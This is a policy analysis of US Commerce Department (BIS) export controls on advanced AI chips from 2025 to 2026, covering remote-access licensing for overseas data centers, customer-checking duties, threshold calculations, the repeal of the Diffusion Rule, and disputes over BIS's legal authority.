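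BIS addressed the problem on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy applied only to chips for companies that were not based in a D:5 country or Macau and had no ultimate parent there. BIS presented this as a clarification, as did the lawyers cited by Liu (2026) in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advised companies that had understood the policy more broadly to re-examine their recent sales.

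BIS probably did intend the exception, since letting Chinese subsidiaries buy the best American chips would have contradicted the other guidance it published on May 13, 2025. But it did not write the exception down for more than a year. BIS could have avoided the problem by issuing a short regulation that restored the earlier text.

Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the guidance came after an anonymous paper circulated in Washington claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". An unnamed chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying at scale. Nvidia replied that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce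 Department had already imposed the licence requirement in a letter to the company.

If Nvidia is right, the most obvious route was closed all along. But the letter may not have bound the many companies that resell Nvidia's chips in servers, so it does not settle the question. According to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump officials themselves worried that Chinese firms had obtained Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. The Straits Times reports in *US Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent* that Warren and fellow Democratic senator Andy Kim called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

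A related gap concerned chip factories, known as foundries. Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In response, BIS issued a separate rule in January 2025 that required foundries to presume that an advanced chip needed an export licence unless they had carried out certain checks. Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) summarizes a letter in which Warren explained to Kessler that this presumption depended on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. If nobody enforces a licence requirement for sending such a chip to Malaysia, for example, a foundry loses nothing by presuming that its chip is restricted. Warren used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act to demand documents from BIS. When she wrote, on July 23, 2026, BIS had not issued the replacement rule it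 had promised 14 months earlier.

The May 2026 guidance was fairly lenient toward data centers. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia that had bought chips during the confusion could therefore perhaps keep running them. The guidance covered only companies that received the chips themselves, so it did not stop the subsidiary's parent in Shanghai from renting chips from a Malaysian-owned provider. Under the 2025 policy statement, that provider would need a license to train the parent's model only if it knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

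## The 2026 rules on remote access to chips

Under the 2025 policy statement, a Chinese company could still rent American chips in most cases, because a provider needed a licence only if it knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In 2026, BIS issued two rules that dealt with renting more directly, one for chips it was newly willing to let into China and one for data centers anywhere outside the United States. Both required a company to find out who would use the chips before shipping them.

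### Customer lists for chips sold to China

Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X.

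The seller applies for the licence and must meet a long list of conditions, some of which protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay American orders, and for each type of chip, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may be at most half of that shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the seller described.

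The other conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200s. As part of its application, the seller must:

- obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to BIS;
- give BIS a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there;
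- confirm that no military, military-intelligence or Entity List party will get remote access;
- verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.

Unlike the training reports BIS proposed in 2024, the customer list has no minimum size and covers customers who never train a model. But the Shanghai cloud company gives the information to the seller, which passes it to BIS, so BIS depends on the company's description of its own customers. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, which will surely be harder in Shanghai than in the United States. The rule requires the list only with the application, so it will go out of date as the company signs up new customers. However, BIS could demand updates as a condition of a particular licence.

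The condition on model weights is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's weight control, which BIS had stopped enforcing only eight months earlier. Unlike that control, it has no size threshold and no exception for publication. Read literally, it would stop the Shanghai company's customers from putting even a small model online, because people not named in the application could download it.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra work at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is barely enough time for a seller to read a Chinese company's customer procedures.

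BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Shanghai company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in China than at its subsidiary in Malaysia, though it could rent them there from another company.

### A licence for data centers with Chinese customers

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies were building data centers there partly to sell computing power to Chinese customers. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on November 15. The rule took effect on November 19, when BIS published it in the Federal Register, and the public has until January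 19, 2027 to comment. Throughout the rule, BIS calls AI "super intelligence", following Executive Order 14434.

The main provision is a new section of the export rules, 744.24. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua among the countries in that group, but most of the customers large enough to matter are presumably Chinese.

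Suppose Potomac, the invented cloud provider in Virginia, has a German subsidiary that rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a developer based in Shanghai. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the total of about 15.8 million is over the threshold. A server maker that knows about this customer needs a licence to send more chips to Frankfurt. Read literally, the rule applies even if the new chips are for German customers, because the test depends on what the data center provides overall. If the subsidiary has 50,000 chips in Frankfurt, a single customer renting 2% of them could delay every later shipment.

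The subsidiary itself may also need a licence, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this can apply even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. If the subsidiary bought its chips for German customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer, it has to apply for a licence. BIS already treated a change of user this way in its May 2025 policy statement, but only for training linked to weapons or military intelligence. The new section also covers users without such links, such as a Shanghai shoe retailer.

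BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it may grant a licence. Its policy on renting chips is therefore more lenient than its policy on owning them. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary applied to buy the same chips, BIS would presume that it should refuse.

National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented from data centers in the United States, because the chips have not left the country and the rule counts in-country transfers only in foreign countries. The Shanghai developer could therefore apparently rent 100,000 H100s from Potomac in Virginia instead of Frankfurt without a licence, as long as Potomac knew of no link to weapons or military intelligence. Because BIS also repealed the control on model weights, the developer could probably take the finished model home, unless the developer was on the Entity List.

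This is a strange gap in a rule that BIS meant to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models. The government can act more easily against a customer in Virginia than against one in Frankfurt, but nobody is required to report the Virginia customer to it.

### How much computing 12 million TPP is

The threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Four cabinets of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are enough, according to National Law Review. Renting 758 H100s at an assumed $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year, which many ordinary companies could afford.

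At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would reach Biden's old reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (758 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 10.5 years.

In 90 days, a more realistic length for a training run, they would perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 2.4% of that threshold. The earlier figures were all much higher:

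| Measure | Size in H100s | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's temporary cluster condition, 2023 | 100,000 | The cluster on which a foreign customer trained |
| Small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 1,700 a year | Chips that one buyer received |
| Data centers that BIS recommended reviewing, May 2025 | 7,100 | The whole data center |
| Section 744.24, November 2026 | 758 | Computing provided to restricted companies |

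BIS says it wants to stop these companies from using American chips to train or run advanced models. The low threshold makes more sense for running models, since a company can serve a finished model to many users on far fewer chips than it needed for training. A low threshold also makes evasion harder. If the threshold were 20,000 chips, a Chinese developer could rent 15,000 from each of several providers without anyone needing a licence.

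Section 744.24 applies according to the customer's nationality, and its threshold mainly exempts small customers. It does not single out the training of the most powerful models, as Biden's threshold had tried to do. A German developer could rent 100,000 H100s in Frankfurt to train a model without falling under the section, while a provider would need a licence to rent 800 of the same chips to a Shanghai retailer for a customer-service chatbot.

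The threshold will probably exclude fewer customers from the rule over time, because it stays fixed while chips improve. A customer needs 758 of Nvidia's H100s to exceed it, but only 223 of the newer B300s. In 2024, BIS had planned to update its threshold for AI training reports as the technology changed. BIS could raise the remote access threshold by amending the regulation, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) names the threshold as a key subject for comments.

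### Linked data centers and indirect customers

Unlike Biden's 2023 test, the new rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. If Potomac's subsidiary put 500 of the Shanghai developer's chips in Frankfurt and 500 in Munich and ran them together, the total would still be 15.8 million TPP.

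Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest of their network. The developer could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies, and each company would apparently remain below the threshold unless they linked their data centers. This arrangement would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would work well for running a finished model.

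Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a more basic uncertainty about whether a provider must combine the computing power it rents to unrelated restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same provider, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, but neither company exceeds the threshold alone. A cautious provider would combine them, and would then have to recalculate the total for all its restricted customers whenever one of them expanded.

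The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes a data center's unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to one.

Suppose Jatobá, the invented Brazilian AI developer, rents 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt. If it trains a model there under contract for a Shanghai bank, the case is fairly clear, and BIS has closed an obvious loophole. The last category is much harder to apply. Jatobá might sell access to one of its own models to thousands of companies worldwide, including a few in China. Those few might together use only a small part of the 5,000 chips, and the data center's operator could not see how much. Jatobá might not know either if a distributor sells its model.

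### What sellers and operators have to find out

A company needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but BIS has made ignorance a much weaker defence.

A server maker must get information from a foreign data center about how it checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. The server maker cannot simply accept that the data center keeps its client list confidential.

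The question about ownership is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight think BIS may be expanding "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. BIS's 2024 proposal set a 25% ownership threshold, but "direct or indirect ownership or control" has no obvious minimum. A data center operator might therefore have to investigate a Frankfurt company in which a Chinese investor holds a small stake.

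Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even if the server maker finds no restricted customers, it must warn the data center that a later restricted use above the threshold would require a licence, and that whoever uses the chips in this way would have to obtain it. BIS also does not let companies use the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content, so building Nvidia chips into a foreign server does not avoid the requirement.

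These checks resemble those in BIS's 2024 proposal, in which Potomac would have supervised its reseller's procedures. But BIS has left out most of the detailed instructions about which documents to examine and how to verify them. The penalty also comes sooner, because a data center with poor customer checks may not get its next delivery of chips. For a growing operator, this is probably a stronger incentive than the threat of a fine from a foreign government.

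Companies will get the information mainly through contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to change their agreements with customers, who may then have to change theirs with their own customers. A large cloud provider can insist on such terms, but a small operator whose biggest customer is another cloud company will find this harder because resellers guard their customer lists, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned in 2024.

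The provider does not have to report each customer to BIS, so most of this information stays with companies until BIS requests it or someone applies for a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS can also act without waiting for an application, by telling a particular company that it needs a licence to send certain items to a certain place or person.

### An exception for recommendation systems

BIS made one exception based on what customers do with the chips. If the exporter files a report with BIS, a data center may provide any amount of computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, advertisements or videos to show users. Online retailers and social media companies run such systems on large numbers of AI chips, and BIS decided that the systems do not pose the same danger to national security.

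The exception applies only if the system does nothing else. A Chinese retailer with 2,000 chips in Frankfurt qualifies if it uses them only to rank products for shoppers. It loses the exception if it also uses them to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

Even if a cloud provider can recognize large-scale training, it may not be able to tell whether a customer is training a language model or a recommendation system, since the two may look much alike from the outside. In practice, the provider will have to ask, and a customer that wants to evade the rule can easily lie and say it is training a recommendation system.

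### Data centers with existing Chinese customers

BIS applied the rule to existing contracts. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence or stop by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. If it continues without a licence, it may "face future export restrictions".

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by the deadline is not enough, so an operator could lose a customer simply because BIS takes too long to decide. BIS also did not say what counts as a significant volume, although WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. The threat is effective mainly against operators that still need American chips, as was the Entity List warning of 2025.

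BIS also claimed that some of these arrangements had broken its 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It now says this rule always covered chips for a data center where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that violated the rule to disclose this voluntarily.

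On this reading, the older rule can apply where the new one does not. Suppose a small data center in Malaysia has 600 H100s and rents 400 of them to a Shanghai company. Those 400 chips amount to 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but they are two thirds of the data center's capacity. Under the older rule, the shipment would have needed a licence if the seller knew in 2024 that the Shanghai company would use the 400 chips.

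Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review expects them to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. There is good evidence against BIS's claims. In October 2023, the month it issued the older rule, BIS told a commenter that it was still considering how to regulate chip rentals. It would have had less to consider if it thought it had just restricted the largest ones. BIS could answer that it was still considering ordinary rentals, and that a data center built mainly for one Chinese company is different because somebody is in effect buying the chips on that company's behalf. That distinction is reasonable, but BIS apparently did not publish the 50% figure until three years later.

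Penalties have a five-year time limit, so a company that shipped chips to such a data center in early 2024 could face a case until early 2029. The company must decide whether to report itself for shipments that its lawyers may have said were legal.

### Five more countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whoever the customers are. It sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will divert chips from these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or worse treatment under the export rules.

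Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter reports each month on what it has sent them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports, including the parties and their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If Potomac builds a data center in Singapore, its supplier can therefore ship the chips and report them. Straits, the invented Singaporean reseller that owns some chips, needs a licence for the same purchase. BIS would judge its application partly on how well Singapore enforces export controls, over which Straits has little influence.

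Potomac's exemption does not cover section 744.24, so Potomac still needs a licence if its Singapore data center provides too much computing to Chinese companies.

Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. The other law firms' summaries do not list this requirement separately, perhaps because exports to the country already needed a licence before the Diffusion Rule.

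### The repeal of the Diffusion Rule

In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it wrote "has never been enforced". The repeal removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement and the division of countries into groups;
- the control on model weights and the rule that extended it to models trained abroad on American chips;
- the exceptions for allied countries and small orders;
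- the program for approved data centers.

Poland and Portugal have therefore returned to their 2024 status, with no general licence requirement, but Brazil has not. The red flag about training for foreign customers has lost its purpose because the models it concerned are no longer on the control list. BIS kept both an exception for certain chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its older rule on foreign-made chips.

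BIS also replaced the part of the foundry rules that Senator Warren had said was not working. Foundries now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere if BIS has not approved or authorized the company that designed them.

The repeal settled the status of the Diffusion Rule from November 2026 onward. It left unclear whether companies had broken the law by relying on the press release during the previous 18 months, although the government would find it awkward to prosecute anyone under a rule it describes this way.

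### Whether BIS had the authority

Requiring a server maker to get a licence fits the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) fairly easily. The server maker ships hardware across a border, and BIS has long required licences for otherwise permitted shipments when the sender knows of a dangerous use. Checking the data center's customers is then a way to find out what the hardware is for.

The licence is harder to justify for a data center that already has its chips. When Potomac's subsidiary starts renting to a Shanghai developer, no hardware moves, and the subsidiary still uses the chips to sell computing power. BIS has to argue that a change in who benefits from the computing is a change in the use of the chips. That argument has some basis, because designing missiles and recommending shoes are clearly different uses of a chip, even if the same company does both. But section 744.24 depends mostly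 on where the customer is based, and a Shanghai retailer may use the chips in the same way as a German one.

BIS also has to explain its 2009 advice that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules. It reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An agency may change its position, and BIS has not dropped the old one entirely, since it still does not apply the export rules to most cloud services. But WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

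Those who argue that BIS lacks this power rely mainly on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly extend ECRA to the remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and BIS supported it. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18. A court could reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, if only to avoid lawsuits. The large House majority does not help BIS unless the bill becomes law, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends.

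A company might not get a quick court ruling on whether the requirement is lawful. ECRA exempts export controls from the usual procedures for challenging agency decisions, so courts may consider the question only when the government tries to punish someone. Until then, most foreign data centers will probably comply despite the requirement's doubtful legality, because they depend on American chips.

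The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS will have to process the licences and investigate violations, and it may do so with less enthusiasm if it did not want the rule. But one phrase in a press release is weak evidence. The Treasury has decades of experience in making banks check their customers, and its involvement could just as well mean that the rule has powerful support.

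### A control that BIS paused for a year

Rules based on ECRA do not lapse when a national emergency ends, but BIS can suspend them at its discretion, as it had done with another rule a year earlier.

On September 29, 2025, BIS put into effect a rule that companies call the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on a similar list of military users, to any company they own at least half of. Before that, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and suppliers could keep selling to the subsidiary until BIS listed it too. The rule also required suppliers to investigate who owns their customers, much as the remote-access rule now does.

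The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it. BIS stayed the rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) connects the suspension with trade negotiations between the United States and China. Companies did not have to comply with the rule during that year, though BIS had not concluded that the loophole was harmless.

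BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule through a Federal Register notice with an end date, which made the legal change clearer to companies than a press release would have. It could suspend section 744.24 just as quickly, because ECRA lets it act without taking comments first. The section mainly affects Chinese companies, so China's government would have reason to raise it in the next trade talks.
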